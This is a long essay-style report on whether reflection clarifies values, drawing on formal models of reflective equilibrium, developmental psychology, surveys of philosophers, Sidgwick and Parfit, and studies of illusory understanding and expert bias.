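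In another test, Freivogel took 30 topics and tried all 2,186 possible sets of starting judgments on each. For a typical topic, 870 of these sets led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different equilibria. This is good evidence against the complaint that people can justify anything by this method. Yet on every topic, each statement was true according to some equilibrium and false according to another, so knowing only that a person had reached equilibrium would not be enough to predict their view on any single question.

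Agreement depended heavily on the weights. When systematicity had a weight of 0.55, 34% of pairs reached the same equilibrium and 57% ended with compatible judgments. When it had a weight of 0.10 and faithfulness had 0.44, the figures fell to 15% and 23%. People in the model agree largely because they share a strong preference for simple theories. Freivogel gave both members of each pair the same weights, so the simulations do not show what happens when one person cares about simplicity and the other does not.

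This bears on MacAskill's suggestion that convergence among well-informed people would be evidence for a correct moral view. Freivogel's statements had no content, so there was no truth to find, but people still moved closer together because they followed the same rules. Partial agreement after a long reflection would therefore be weak evidence of moral truth, unless we had some independent reason to think that simple moral theories are more likely to be true.

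Real topics may produce less agreement than the simulations, which used only seven statements. Freivogel notes that a detailed application of the method can easily involve more than a hundred, with many more chances for ties. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a different model in which every individual is certain to reach equilibrium, and still found it surprisingly hard for a community to settle on a small number of equilibria. Results also depend on the details of the model. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* compares the original model with three variants and concludes that the best choice depends on the intended use.

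Unlike Freivogel's imagined people, Nora and her brother can talk to each other. If they reached different equilibria, they could trace where their reasoning diverged, as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests. They might have started with different judgments, resolved the same conflict differently, or considered different principles. At each point, they could ask whether one of them had made a better decision. If both were still content with every step, Scanlon would accept that the two views may be equally justified.

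### Bad judgments that survive

Agreement would not be worth much if everyone started from the same mistake. In 2010, the philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued that someone can follow the method perfectly and still reach an outrageous conclusion. A man might sincerely believe that people are sometimes morally required to kill at random. If he is calm, well informed and confident, and has nothing to gain, Rawls's conditions do not exclude his judgment. He could then adjust his principles and his other judgments until everything fits. If his conclusion is still unreasonable, reaching equilibrium is not enough to make a view reasonable.

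One remedy would be to admit only judgments that are already justified. Most defenders of the method reject this because it would require people to decide which moral judgments are justified before considering the arguments.

Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, reply that critics can fairly expect a method to help people find their mistakes, but not to turn arbitrary judgments into sensible ones. They think the wide version meets that standard. Their example is the gambler's fallacy, such as the belief that black is due after a run of red at roulette. A gambler could make up a principle to match the belief, but would then have to reconcile it with probability theory. The man who believes in random killing may have similar trouble reconciling his view with his other beliefs about why people's lives matter. If he cannot, he never reaches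 equilibrium, and the method does not support his view.

This reply works better for gambling than for ethics. Mathematicians agree about probability, and the gambler can lose money. No moral theory has the same standing, and a patient enough fanatic who approves of random killing could revise every belief that conflicts with it.

Beisbart and Brun also answer that a good fit can strengthen judgments that already have some credibility but cannot create credibility from nothing, so at least some of the judgments in the final equilibrium must be credible on other grounds. This is sensible, but it concedes much to Kelly and McGrath, since a perfect fit no longer justifies a view by itself. Beisbart and Brun leave the question of which judgments have this credibility to other theories, such as theories of perception, memory or intuition.

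If Gloor is right that people partly discover and partly make their idealised values, the man's equilibrium might accurately describe what he values, and the problem would be that he is dangerous. But even on Gloor's view, he could have started from something he would disown, such as a judgment he absorbed from a violent father. Nora can check her own starting judgments for this by asking where each one came from and whether she would still trust it if she had learned it elsewhere.

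### Good judgments that may not survive

Bernard Williams argued in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge. His argument concerns words such as "cruel", "cowardly" and "ungrateful", which both describe and evaluate. People can use these words correctly or incorrectly. If Nora calls a friend ungrateful for never thanking her, and then learns that the friend's thank-you letter got lost in the post, she takes back what she said.

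Williams imagines a society whose members use words like "cruel" and "cowardly" confidently and seldom ask general questions about them. They apply the words carefully, have good grounds for what they say and correct their mistakes. Williams thinks that, on one plausible understanding of what they are doing, they know that certain acts are cruel or cowardly, much as people know other things. Then they begin to reflect on whether anyone should live by one of these ideas, and it stops guiding them. They can no longer sincerely make judgments with it, so they lose the knowledge those judgments expressed, and they may not have gained other ethical knowledge to replace it. Williams does not recommend giving up reflection, which he thinks is impossible anyway, and he accepts that it can bring other kinds of understanding.

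Critics can reply that reflection did not destroy any knowledge these people had. For example, everyone in a village may agree that refusing a duel is dishonourable. If "dishonourable" implies that there is good reason to despise the man who refused, and there is no such reason, then the judgment was false, so nobody knew it. If the word means only that he broke the village's code, the villagers still know that he broke it after they stop caring about the code.

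The reply is convincing about duels because most people now agree that there was no good reason to despise the man. It is less convincing where the reason may be real. Suppose Nora knew that it would be ungrateful to do nothing for the hospice, then talked herself out of that belief because she could not find a principle that explained it. If she did have a reason to give, she has lost a true belief that she had good grounds for. To say that she never knew it, the critic must first show that gratitude gave her no reason to give, and her failure to find a principle does not show that.

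Something similar happened in the formal model, where Nora's debt to the nurses disappeared because no principle supported it. Judgments about loyalty, gratitude or honour are probably more likely to be lost this way than judgments about numbers, because they depend on particular people and histories that a short principle leaves out. Ben may have lost his rule about looking after the place he lives in for the same reason.

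Nora can protect herself to some extent by recording why she gives up each judgment. If she finds evidence against it, or it contradicts something she is surer of, she has good reason to give it up. If she just has no principle that supports it, she can leave it on the list and see whether she still believes it next month. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of reflective equilibrium that would allow this, in which people make their judgments agree with one another without having to derive each one from a principle. This would leave her values less tidy, and she would have to decide some conflicts case by case. But she could use principles to compare malaria charities and still send the nurses a cheque.

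## What years of reflection have done to people's values

The experiments on jam and posters lasted minutes, and the computer simulations did not study real people. The evidence on years of reflection comes mostly from people who reflected a great deal for their own reasons: university students, young adults choosing a direction in life, and professional philosophers. They were not randomly assigned to reflect, so some of the apparent effect of reflection may come from growing older, or from existing differences between people who choose to reflect and people who don't.

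### Students who seemed to lose their principles

In the 1950s, the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg began interviewing boys from the Chicago area about moral dilemmas, and he reinterviewed many of them every few years. In the best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz can't afford the drug that would save his dying wife and must decide whether to steal it. Kohlberg sorted the answers into six stages by the reasons given, whatever the verdict. *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (Crain, 1985) describes the theory as building on Jean Piaget's work on children and going well beyond it. At Stage 2, people reason that everyone has their own interests and may pursue them. At Stage 4 they appeal to law and social order, and at Stage 5 to rights and agreements that laws ought to respect.

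In 1969 Kohlberg and Richard Kramer reported that about a fifth of the middle-class students in the sample had fallen back to a lower stage between the end of school and their second or third year of college, although the theory implied that people move up the stages without falling back. These students had been among the most advanced at school, where they gave a mixture of Stage 4 and Stage 5 reasons. In college they said that morality was relative and that people should do what suits them, which Kohlberg and Kramer scored as Stage 2. By about the age of 25, all of them had returned to a mixture of Stages 4 and 5, with slightly more of Stage 5 than before.

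In 1973, Kohlberg gave up the view that a few years of hard thinking had made these students lose their principles and then regain them in better order. Children at Stage 2 have not yet grasped society's point of view, but the students understood it well and were asking why it should bind them. He now placed them between Stages 4 and 5, at "Stage 4½". He also decided that most of what he had scored as Stage 5 when they were at school was a sophisticated form of Stage 4. On this new reading, the students had lost confidence in conventions before they had any principles to replace them.

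Anne Colby, Kohlberg and others later used a stricter manual to rescore 20 years of interviews with 58 of the participants. People dropped to a lower stage between consecutive interviews in only about 5% of cases, few enough to be scoring error. That is reassuring, but the researchers had rewritten the manual partly because the old one gave results that their theory ruled out. What the students said supports the new interpretation more than the 5% figure does, since a ten-year-old cannot criticise conventional morality from the outside.

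Ben's story can also be read in either of these two ways, as reflection destroying a working outlook or as reflection exposing a weakness. Trained researchers who had the full transcripts from Kohlberg's sample first chose one reading and then switched to the other. Someone who has only a friend's memory of what they used to believe should be cautious about accepting either reading.

Of the six kinds of clarity, Kohlberg's scores come closest to measuring consistency, because people at higher stages are supposed to have reasons that hold up when rules conflict. But they don't measure any of the six directly, and they don't show whether the students felt clear or would have made the same choice about Heinz a month later. The original finding was also based on very few people, probably fewer than ten. Something other than reflection may have brought them out of relativism, since by 25 most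 had jobs and some had families. Kohlberg came to think that people needed responsibility for others, and choices they couldn't take back, to develop principles of their own.

William Perry, who ran a study-counselling office at Harvard, found a similar path with less structured interviews. *Moral Development Theory* (Gross, 1980) recounts how his team followed Harvard and Radcliffe undergraduates from arrival to graduation between 1954 and 1963. At the end of each year, interviewers asked students what had stood out for them and let them talk.

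Many of the students Perry studied arrived expecting their teachers to know the right answers. They then found that authorities disagreed, and some concluded that everyone had a right to their own opinion. Later they noticed that some opinions had better support than others, though often more than one was well supported. In the last part of Perry's scheme, students committed themselves to a career, a faith or a set of values while accepting that a reasonable person could choose otherwise. Some never did, and instead put off choosing for a year or more, used relativism as an excuse for not caring, or went back to the certainties they had come with.

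Perry's committed students resemble Ann, who may have been surer of her own views but less sure that everyone else was wrong. They also formed some of their values by choosing them, which is roughly what Gloor recommends to people whose values are under-defined. Perry recorded, in the students' own words, how clear they felt, but he had no test of whether their commitments lasted. He also drew his scheme from the same interviews it describes. He had no comparison group of people the same age who had gone straight to work, so four years of growing up might have produced much of the pattern even without college.

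### Exploring and ruminating

Perry's interviews suggest that some students made progress during that time while others got stuck. Psychologists who study identity have tried to measure this difference. In the 1960s, James Marcia classified young people by whether they had explored alternatives and made commitments. Some had explored and then committed, some were still exploring, and others had neither explored nor committed. The rest had firm commitments they had never examined, often their parents', which Marcia called foreclosure.

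Luyckx, Goossens and colleagues (2006), in *Unpacking commitment and exploration*, split each half of this scheme, exploration and commitment, into two parts. Exploration can be in breadth, which means considering different options, or in depth, which means examining an option already chosen. Making a commitment is separate from identifying with it, since a medical student can be certain of becoming a doctor and feel nothing about it. Among 565 young adults, a model with all four parts fitted the answers better than simpler models.

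That left a puzzle, because studies had linked exploration both with openness and curiosity and with anxiety and depression. In 2008, Luyckx's group proposed that the questionnaires had mixed up two activities. They added a fifth scale for ruminative exploration, with statements about constantly wondering which direction one's life should take and finding it hard to stop. They then compared all the forms of exploration in two samples totalling 703 people in late adolescence:

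| Form of exploration | Distress | Style of thinking about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| In breadth (considering options) | No relation | Related to self-reflection |
| In depth (examining the chosen option) | No relation | Related to self-reflection |
| Ruminative (going over the same doubts) | Higher | Related to self-rumination |

Exploration's bad reputation therefore seems to come from the ruminative kind. But the other two kinds were not associated with greater wellbeing, so this is not evidence that reflection makes people happier. In *Ruminative exploration and reconsideration of commitment as risk factors*, Beyers and Luyckx (2015) studied two suspected risks, rumination and reconsidering existing commitments, in 4,259 Belgians aged 14 to 30.

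The Belgian data cover each person at only one point in time, so they can't show whether rumination prevents people from settling on a direction. People may ruminate because they are unhappy. They may also ruminate for longer when their options really are evenly balanced, in which case rumination would be a symptom of under-defined values as much as a bad habit.

Some studies have followed the same people over time to measure commitment and exploration in depth. The average strength of commitments stays about the same from early to late adolescence, and those with the strongest commitments at the start tend to have the strongest later. But exploration in depth increases from middle to late adolescence in both boys and girls. On average, then, young people think more about their commitments as they get older, without holding them any more or less firmly.

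All of these scales measure how clear people feel, mostly about their life plans, which only partly overlap with their values. Nora could score high on commitment because she knows she wants to stay a teacher. The usual questionnaires also cover current but not past exploration, so they can't distinguish people who thought hard and then stopped from people who never started. Both groups report firm commitments and little exploration.

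### What professional philosophers believe

Philosophers have usually reflected for much longer than students, and more directly about values. In 2009, David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed the staff of 99 leading philosophy departments, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 931 of the 1,972 replied. Bourget and Chalmers (2014) point out in *What do philosophers believe?* that one could treat the results as expert testimony, because the respondents have thought about these questions for years. They decline to do so themselves because philosophy arguably converges less over time than science does.

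On ethics, about 26% of respondents accepted or leaned towards deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. Another 24% favoured consequentialism, which judges everything by results, and 18% favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character. The remaining 32% gave some other answer. On whether there are moral truths, 56% favoured realism, the view that there are, and 28% favoured anti-realism.

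Few of the "other" answers seem to have come from people who were undecided. Econlib (2009) published figures for all 3,226 people who took the survey, including students and other volunteers. It lists the answers to the question about moral theories from most to least common, stopping at 4%, and "undecided" isn't among them, so presumably no more than about 4% chose it. Another 7% accepted more than one theory. More people were uncertain about the theory they chose. Of those who picked exactly one, 65% only leaned towards it, compared with 49% on the question of realism against anti-realism.

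A second survey, in 2020, reached a broader group of 1,785 philosophers and made it easier to endorse more than one answer. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism, with some counted under more than one. They agreed much more on certain practical questions. About 82% said that early abortion is permissible, and 75% said that capital punishment is not. Philosophers can apparently reach the same judgment from different theories, but they may also agree because they share a political outlook, perhaps one they held before reading any philosophy.

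These answers measure determinacy in a loose way, and convergence between people more directly. To measure stability, the surveys have to catch the same people twice. Some philosophers did answer both times, and their views on moral theory shifted like this:

| Answer | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology only | 22.8% | 20.8% |
| Consequentialism only | 29.4% | 23.7% |
| Virtue ethics only | 16.0% | 18.7% |
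| Several, none or another answer | 31.8% | 36.8% |

On the 30 questions that appeared in both surveys, most shifts were under 2 percentage points. Bourget and Chalmers took this as some confirmation that philosophers don't often change their views. But opposite changes cancel out in group totals, so the table shows only that at least 7.7% changed their answer on moral theory in eleven years, and the true share could be several times that. Some of the growth in the last row probably comes from the new form.

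The largest shift on any question was in the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. The share of these philosophers who would divert it fell from 75% to 67%. It is unclear whether eleven years of argument caused the drop or something more trivial did, because the 2020 survey and earlier experiments both found that philosophers' answers to trolley cases depend on the order in which they read them.

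Comparing philosophers by age is another rough check. If decades of work drew them towards one moral theory, older philosophers should favour it more. None of the three theories was among the views most closely tied to age in the 2020 survey, while younger philosophers were clearly more likely to be vegan. Each generation may have started somewhere different and moved towards the same place, but there is no sign of this in the surveys.

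### Specialists and other philosophers

The 2020 survey also allows a comparison between specialists in a topic and the rest of the profession. The percentages here exclude "other" answers.

| Specialists in | View | Specialists | Other philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative ethics | Deontology | 49% | 37% |
| Normative ethics | Divert the trolley | 88% | 82% |
| Normative ethics | Morality rests on general principles | 76% | 59% |
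| Applied ethics | Eating meat is permissible | 41% | 55% |
| Philosophy of religion | God exists | 78% | 17% |

Specialists in ethics are somewhat more united than their colleagues on some of these questions, but half of them still don't favour deontology. Bourget and Chalmers report that in 2009, specialists across all fields were slightly more likely than non-specialists to reject the choice they were offered (15.4% against 12.2%). This might mean that their views were less determinate, but it might equally mean that they knew exactly what they thought and couldn't find it among the options.

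The last row of the table suggests that the other rows may also reflect who chooses a specialty, rather than the effect of studying it. Believers are much more likely to study arguments for God, and hardly anyone thinks that doing so converts most atheists. Similarly, people who feel strongly that some acts are forbidden whatever the consequences may be drawn to ethics, and people who already have doubts about eating meat may go into applied ethics. The surveys can't separate these explanations, because nobody asked the specialists what they believed before they specialised.

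### Sidgwick and Parfit

Surveys reduce a lifetime of thought to a tick. Two philosophers left enough in writing to show what happened along the way.

Henry Sidgwick published *The Methods of Ethics* in 1874 and kept revising it until he died in 1900. He compared three ways of deciding what to do: pursue one's own happiness, follow the rules of common-sense morality, or promote everyone's happiness. He made real progress with common-sense morality, arguing that when people try to make its rules precise, they have to settle the exceptions by asking what would do the most good. He concluded that following common-sense morality and promoting everyone's happiness largely fit together.

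That left two principles, and both seemed undeniable to Sidgwick. The first is that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than another's. The second is that it seems reasonable for each person to care especially about how their own life goes, since it's the only one they have to live. The two usually agree, because kind and honest people tend to do well, but sometimes they conflict. If Nora will need her $50,000 in old age, the first principle may support giving it away and the second keeping it. Sidgwick saw that a God who rewarded sacrifice would remove the conflict, but he couldn't prove that such a God existed. In 1882 he helped found a society to investigate, among other things, whether people survive death, but its work didn't settle the matter either. The first edition of his book ended on the word "failure". He softened the ending in later editions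 but left the conflict unresolved.

By most measures, Sidgwick's reflection succeeded. His views were unusually consistent and well ordered, and they remained stable for a quarter of a century. They were indeterminate only where self-interest and the general good conflict, and he could state that limit exactly. It didn't stop him from acting on his values. In 1869, already deep in these questions, he had resigned his Cambridge fellowship because he could no longer honestly affirm the doctrines of the Church of England.

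Derek Parfit admired Sidgwick's book above any other in ethics and thought about the same conflict for decades. He concluded that reasons of self-interest and impartial reasons can be compared only very roughly, so people often have sufficient reason to act on either. On this view, Nora could rationally keep the money or give it away. Parfit took this to mean that either choice was permitted, whereas Sidgwick called the same situation a contradiction in reason. Two people whose values leave much the same question unsettled can therefore report very different amounts of clarity.

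Disagreement troubled Parfit more. He thought that if thoughtful people could never agree about morality, that would be a reason to doubt there was any truth to find, and that he and others would then have wasted much of their lives. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that the main moral traditions had been climbing the same mountain on different sides. He started from a revised version of Kant's view, on which people ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally choose for everyone to accept. Parfit claimed that everyone has strong enough reason to choose the principles that would make things go best, even the people who would lose by them, and that no rival principles pass the same test. If so, the revised Kantian view picks out the principles that have the best results, which is a form of consequentialism. He also argued that T. M. Scanlon's view, on which an act is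 wrong if it breaks principles nobody could reasonably reject, picks out the same principles.

The first objections appeared in the same book, which printed replies from four philosophers. Susan Wolf doubted that a single theory was worth having, because the traditions protect different values that conflict, such as autonomy and welfare. Scanlon's theory is also hard to merge with the others, because it compares individuals' complaints one at a time, so many small benefits can't simply add up to outweigh one person's large loss. Parfit needed him to relax this restriction. A critic can also reject the central step, since someone who would die under the best principles may have good reason not to choose them. The merger also leaves out many consequentialists, who judge each act by its results and not by whether it follows the best principles. And even if everyone agreed on which acts are wrong,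 they could still disagree about why.

Parfit argued that rival thinkers should converge, and he brought their theories together partly by revising each one. His critics, who understood the argument as well as anyone, mostly kept their views, and nine years later the profession was still split three ways. In 1984 Parfit had also hoped to find a theory that would resolve the mere addition paradox, and he was still working on it when he died in 2017.

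### Who reflects, and on what

Sidgwick and Parfit were unusual to begin with. Most people who are bothered by a conflict between self-interest and the general good don't spend thirty years on it. Those who do may have an exceptional need for their values to fit together, and may feel a remaining gap more keenly than others would. Surveys of professors, on the other hand, can understate how much reflection confuses people, because students who decide that moral philosophy leads nowhere tend to leave, and they include some of the most confused. The surveys also miss people who settled their values in a year and left to act on them. It isn't clear which of these distortions is largest.

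The choice of questions more predictably understates how much philosophers agree. Bourget and Chalmers picked topics that philosophers widely discuss, and philosophers seldom discuss what they have settled. The survey didn't ask whether slavery is wrong, or whether a child's suffering matters less if she belongs to another race, although able thinkers once got both wrong. A survey that included every moral question philosophers have ever argued about would find far more agreement. The three-way split on moral theory is therefore good evidence that long reflection leaves some important questions open, but not that it leaves people confused about values in general.

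Something similar probably happens within one person. In the first week of her month, Nora decided that a dying man in her town matters no more than a dying child in Malawi, and then largely stopped thinking about it. She kept thinking about the question she couldn't answer, about people who do not exist yet. If she continued for ten years, she might settle a dozen more questions and forget they were ever difficult, while the hardest two or three took up all her attention. She would then feel more confused than she was at the start, even though she had settled more of her values. A dated list of the questions she had settled would help her judge her progress more fairly.

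## Telling those who have reflected much from those who only believe they have

Nora's brother says he has thought for years about whom people should help, and is now sure it should be those nearby. His certainty is some evidence that long reflection can settle the question if he has worked through the alternatives, but she can learn very little about reflection from it if he has mostly repeated the same three points to friends who agree with him.

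The difference between having reflected much and only believing so could reverse what a survey seems to show. Suppose 100 people say they have reflected much on their values, but only 20 have considered serious alternatives and tried to answer objections to their own view. The other 80 sincerely believe they have.

| | People | Report clear values | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have reflected much | 20 | 6 | 30% |
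| Only believe they have | 80 | 64 | 80% |
| All who say they have | 100 | 70 | 70% |

Suppose also that, of another 100 people who say they have reflected little, 50 report clear values. The survey would then link reflection with clarity, at 70% against 50%, although only 30% of the real reflectors report clear values. That 30% would not prove that reflection confuses people, since people who are unsure to begin with may reflect more. The survey could also understate clarity among the real reflectors, if most of the 80 had spent years worrying and felt less clear than the real reflectors did.

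The same numbers make it hard to choose an adviser. If Nora looks for someone who has clear values and claims to have reflected on them at length, she will find 70 people, 64 of whom have not done so.

### Reflection and insight

Psychologists have tried to separate how much people reflect from how well they feel they understand themselves. In *The Self-Reflection and Insight Scale*, Grant, Franklin and Langford (2002) had students rate 20 statements from 1 to 6. Twelve were about reflection, such as "I frequently take time to reflect on my thoughts", and eight were about insight, such as "I usually know why I feel the way I do". Among 260 students, the two scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). In another group of 121, students who reported more reflection tended to report less insight (−0.31).

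The researchers also asked these 121 students whether they regularly kept a diary about their thoughts and feelings, and expected those who did to have more insight. The 37 diary keepers scored higher on reflection than the other 84 (51.0 against 48.1 out of 72) but lower on insight (25.4 against 27.1 out of 48). Grant and colleagues suggest that some diary keepers wrote to relieve unpleasant feelings rather than to understand them. The students also chose for themselves whether to keep a diary, so those who were already confused may have been more likely to start one.

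The insight score is a self-report, close to what this report calls felt clarity. The shoppers who explained their choice between identical stockings would presumably have said they knew why they chose. A diary keeper who says her feelings often puzzle her may understand herself better than a student who has never checked whether he understands himself. The scale therefore can't be used to identify who has real insight, but it does show that people who say they reflect a lot don't, on average, claim to understand themselves better than other people do.

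People who say they have thought about themselves for years may have been ruminating, like some of the young adults in the identity studies. Trapnell and Campbell (1999), in *Private self-consciousness and the five-factor model of personality*, had already distinguished rumination from reflection to explain why people who paid more attention to their inner lives had more accurate self-knowledge but were also more distressed. An earlier thesis by Trapnell, *Self-consciousness and the five factor model of personality*, had traced rumination to threats, losses or injustices to oneself, and reflection to curiosity. The thesis attributes the distress to rumination and the self-knowledge to reflection.

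A man who has spent ten years asking whether he let his dying father down has thought hard about something he values, but he may never have asked how much loyalty should count against other things. Asking people what they were trying to find out is therefore more useful than asking how long they spent on it. Even the newer scale may not fully separate these two kinds of thinking, since students with higher reflection scores were also more anxious (0.32).

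### When people have to explain what they think they understand

People can also overestimate how much they have reflected on an idea because it has become familiar. In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil described what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* sets out their method. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale and rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of the items work, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, they gave themselves lower scores.

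The drop was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Researchers have since found the illusion in experts and children too. Part of the illusion may come from misunderstanding the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people asked how a device works may think of how to use it, which they do know. Something similar could happen with values. Nora's brother may know exactly which charities his principle favours and still be unable to explain why anyone should accept the principle.

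Easy access to explanations may make the illusion worse. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may believe they know whatever they can quickly get from a search engine or an AI. Someone who has read a good summary of the mere addition paradox might feel they have worked through it, although they have never had to choose which judgment to give up.

Fernbach and colleagues (2013) applied the idea to political opinions in *Political Extremism*. They predicted that people who had to explain how a policy would work would notice how little they understood and take more moderate positions, and their experiments supported this. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) repeated two of the experiments in three samples of 306, 405 and 343 people, but none of the key effects was statistically significant.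 FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, a record of replication attempts, also lists a 2023 study by Walker and colleagues, who found that people took more extreme positions when they put their understanding into words.

Participants in Crawford and Ruscio's studies still reported understanding the policies less after explaining them. So explaining seems to expose gaps in people's understanding without reliably changing their opinions. There is also some evidence that explaining a policy moderates opinions only on issues people judge by their consequences, not on those where they hold a value they refuse to trade off. If so, people's deepest values may be the least likely to change when their explanations fail.

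We can judge whether someone has reflected on a value only by how much their rating of their own understanding changes when they try to explain it. Nora could ask her brother to rate from 1 to 7 how well he understands why nearness should count, write out the argument step by step, and rate himself again. If he drops from 6 to 3, he had probably thought about it less than he believed. But the rating might also fall because some values have no further steps to explain. He may care about his neighbours for their own sake, and have fully understood that before anyone asked him for an argument.

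### Philosophers who said their opinions were settled

Professional philosophers have at least done a lot of explaining, so their answers to moral cases should be hard to shift. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* by changing the order of the cases. One pair was based on the trolley problem, with a runaway boxcar heading towards five people. In Switch, someone diverts it towards one person, and in Push, someone stops it by pushing a man into its path. People usually judge pushing to be worse, but if they read Push first, they are more likely to judge Switch just as harshly.

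The order affected philosophers about as much as other people, including academics in other fields. It even seemed to affect which principles they endorsed. The doctrine of double effect says, roughly, that it is worse to harm someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. Afterwards, 62% of the philosophers who had read Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first.

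These philosophers may have answered carelessly, or may never have thought much about such cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested both possibilities in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had them in other subjects. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long over the first boxcar case, a median of 98 seconds against 49, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much.

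Some participants read a third case, Drop, instead of Push. In Drop, someone pulls a lever that drops a person through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path. The table gives the share of participants who rated their two cases equally good or bad.

| Participants | Cases | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone | Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
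| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics | Either pair | 26% | 56% |
| Other philosophers | Either pair | 42% | 52% |

Of the philosophers, 40% said they had already formed a stable opinion on these issues, and 20% claimed expertise. The researchers found no sign that the order affected either group less than other philosophers. The shift looks larger among the ethics specialists, but the difference could be due to chance. The comparison included only 99 specialists, so their true shift could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 48 percentage points.

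The wording of a choice mattered even more. In one case, a disease was expected to kill 800 people. Participants could save 200 for certain or take a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Others read the same options described in terms of how many would die. Across this case and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers preferred the gamble when they read about people being saved, and 79% when they read about people dying. The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%.

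Order effects can be rational, since reading about Push may draw attention to something that also matters in Switch. But someone who had thought the issue through would not need the reminder, and most of these philosophers already knew the cases. A better reason for caution is that the effect on principles did not recur in 2015, when 59% endorsed the doctrine in one order and 62% in the other. Philosophers' principles may be steadier than their reactions to cases.

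Later studies have confirmed the order effects, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. Specialists can also be influenced by things they would hardly count as reasons. In *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) found that personality was related to judgments about free will even among people with verifiable expertise on the subject.

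Schwitzgebel and Cushman say they would still not expect the order of the cases to change the verdict of a philosopher such as Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote a famous paper on the trolley problem. They may be right, since the results are group averages and the order may not have affected many individuals. But asking people whether they had a settled opinion could not identify those it did affect.

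### Skill at finding reasons

Someone who has practised moral argument for years may have become better at finding the truth, or better at defending what they already wanted to believe. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, argue that the second is common even among professionals. They say people rationalise when something that is poor evidence for a conclusion, such as self-interest, makes them favour it and then biases their search for reasons.

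Their example is Dana, who gets a $20 bill instead of a $1 bill in change from a newspaper seller. She tells herself that he should be more careful, that he has sold her wet newspapers, and that everyone keeps the extra money. They propose two questions about such cases. If these reasons had not been available, would she have found others and stayed as confident? If she had not wanted the money, would she have thought the reasons good enough? If the answer to the first is yes and the answer to the second is no, she is probably rationalising.

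People can adjust how much weight they give different considerations in the same way. In a 2002 experiment that Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe, participants assessed college applicants who had either good test scores and mediocre school results or the reverse. More prejudiced participants tended to give more weight to whichever measure a Black applicant had done worse on. Either ranking of the criteria would have looked reasonable by itself. Nora's brother could decide that certainty matters most when the hospice offers more of it, and that need matters most when the hospice is short of money.

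Intelligence offers little protection against bias. Schwitzgebel and Ellis cite a review that found that people's bias towards their own side is largely unrelated to their cognitive ability, and other work in which people who reasoned more explicitly showed more motivated thinking. Knowledge also gives people more material for excuses. Looking inward may not help either, because people tend to see less bias in themselves than in others. Someone who looks for their own bias and finds none may become more confident without becoming less biased.

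The evidence does not show that philosophers are worse than other people. In a 2014 study by Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, ethicists' moral opinions matched their behaviour about as closely as other professors' did. If ethicists were unusually good at living by their conclusions, or at adjusting their conclusions to suit their lives, the match should have been closer. Schwitzgebel and Ellis also point to people whom Peter Singer has convinced to give away much of their money. Presumably few of them wanted that conclusion before they heard the argument. Uncomfortable conclusions are therefore better evidence of real reflection than convenient ones, although some people welcome uncomfortable conclusions because they enjoy thinking of themselves as demanding.

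### Kornblith's case against reflection

The philosopher Hilary Kornblith draws the broader conclusion in *On Reflection* (2012) that philosophers greatly overrate reflection as a way of improving beliefs. Ambardekar (2024) separates two arguments for this in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, a reply in the philosophy journal *Ergo*. One is that people cannot reliably identify why they believe what they do, so when they examine their reasons they often examine the wrong ones. The other is that reflection seldom changes beliefs for the better. People remember evidence for their own side and judge it leniently, so they usually end up more confident in the same beliefs, which Kornblith calls self-congratulation.

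If Kornblith is right, the 80 people in the invented count might be correct about how much they have thought. They might have spent thousands of hours on it and grown more confident because each hour seemed to confirm their view. The coherence shifts described earlier could add to that confidence. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, also thinks people are generally overconfident in philosophy.

Ambardekar answers the first argument with the example of a detective who suspects a butler out of prejudice he can't detect. The detective can still recheck the evidence and find that it points to someone else, without learning why he suspected the butler. This reply works less well for values, because much of the evidence about what Nora values consists of her own reactions. She can notice that she is drawn to the hospice without knowing why, but she may need to know why to decide how much the feeling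 should count.

Ambardekar replies to the second argument that even if Kornblith is right about people who reflect alone, the evidence does not extend to people who reflect together. People are much better at criticising other people's arguments than their own. In one experiment, researchers showed participants their own arguments as if someone else had written them. More than half of the participants who believed this rejected the argument, and they were more likely to reject it if it was invalid.

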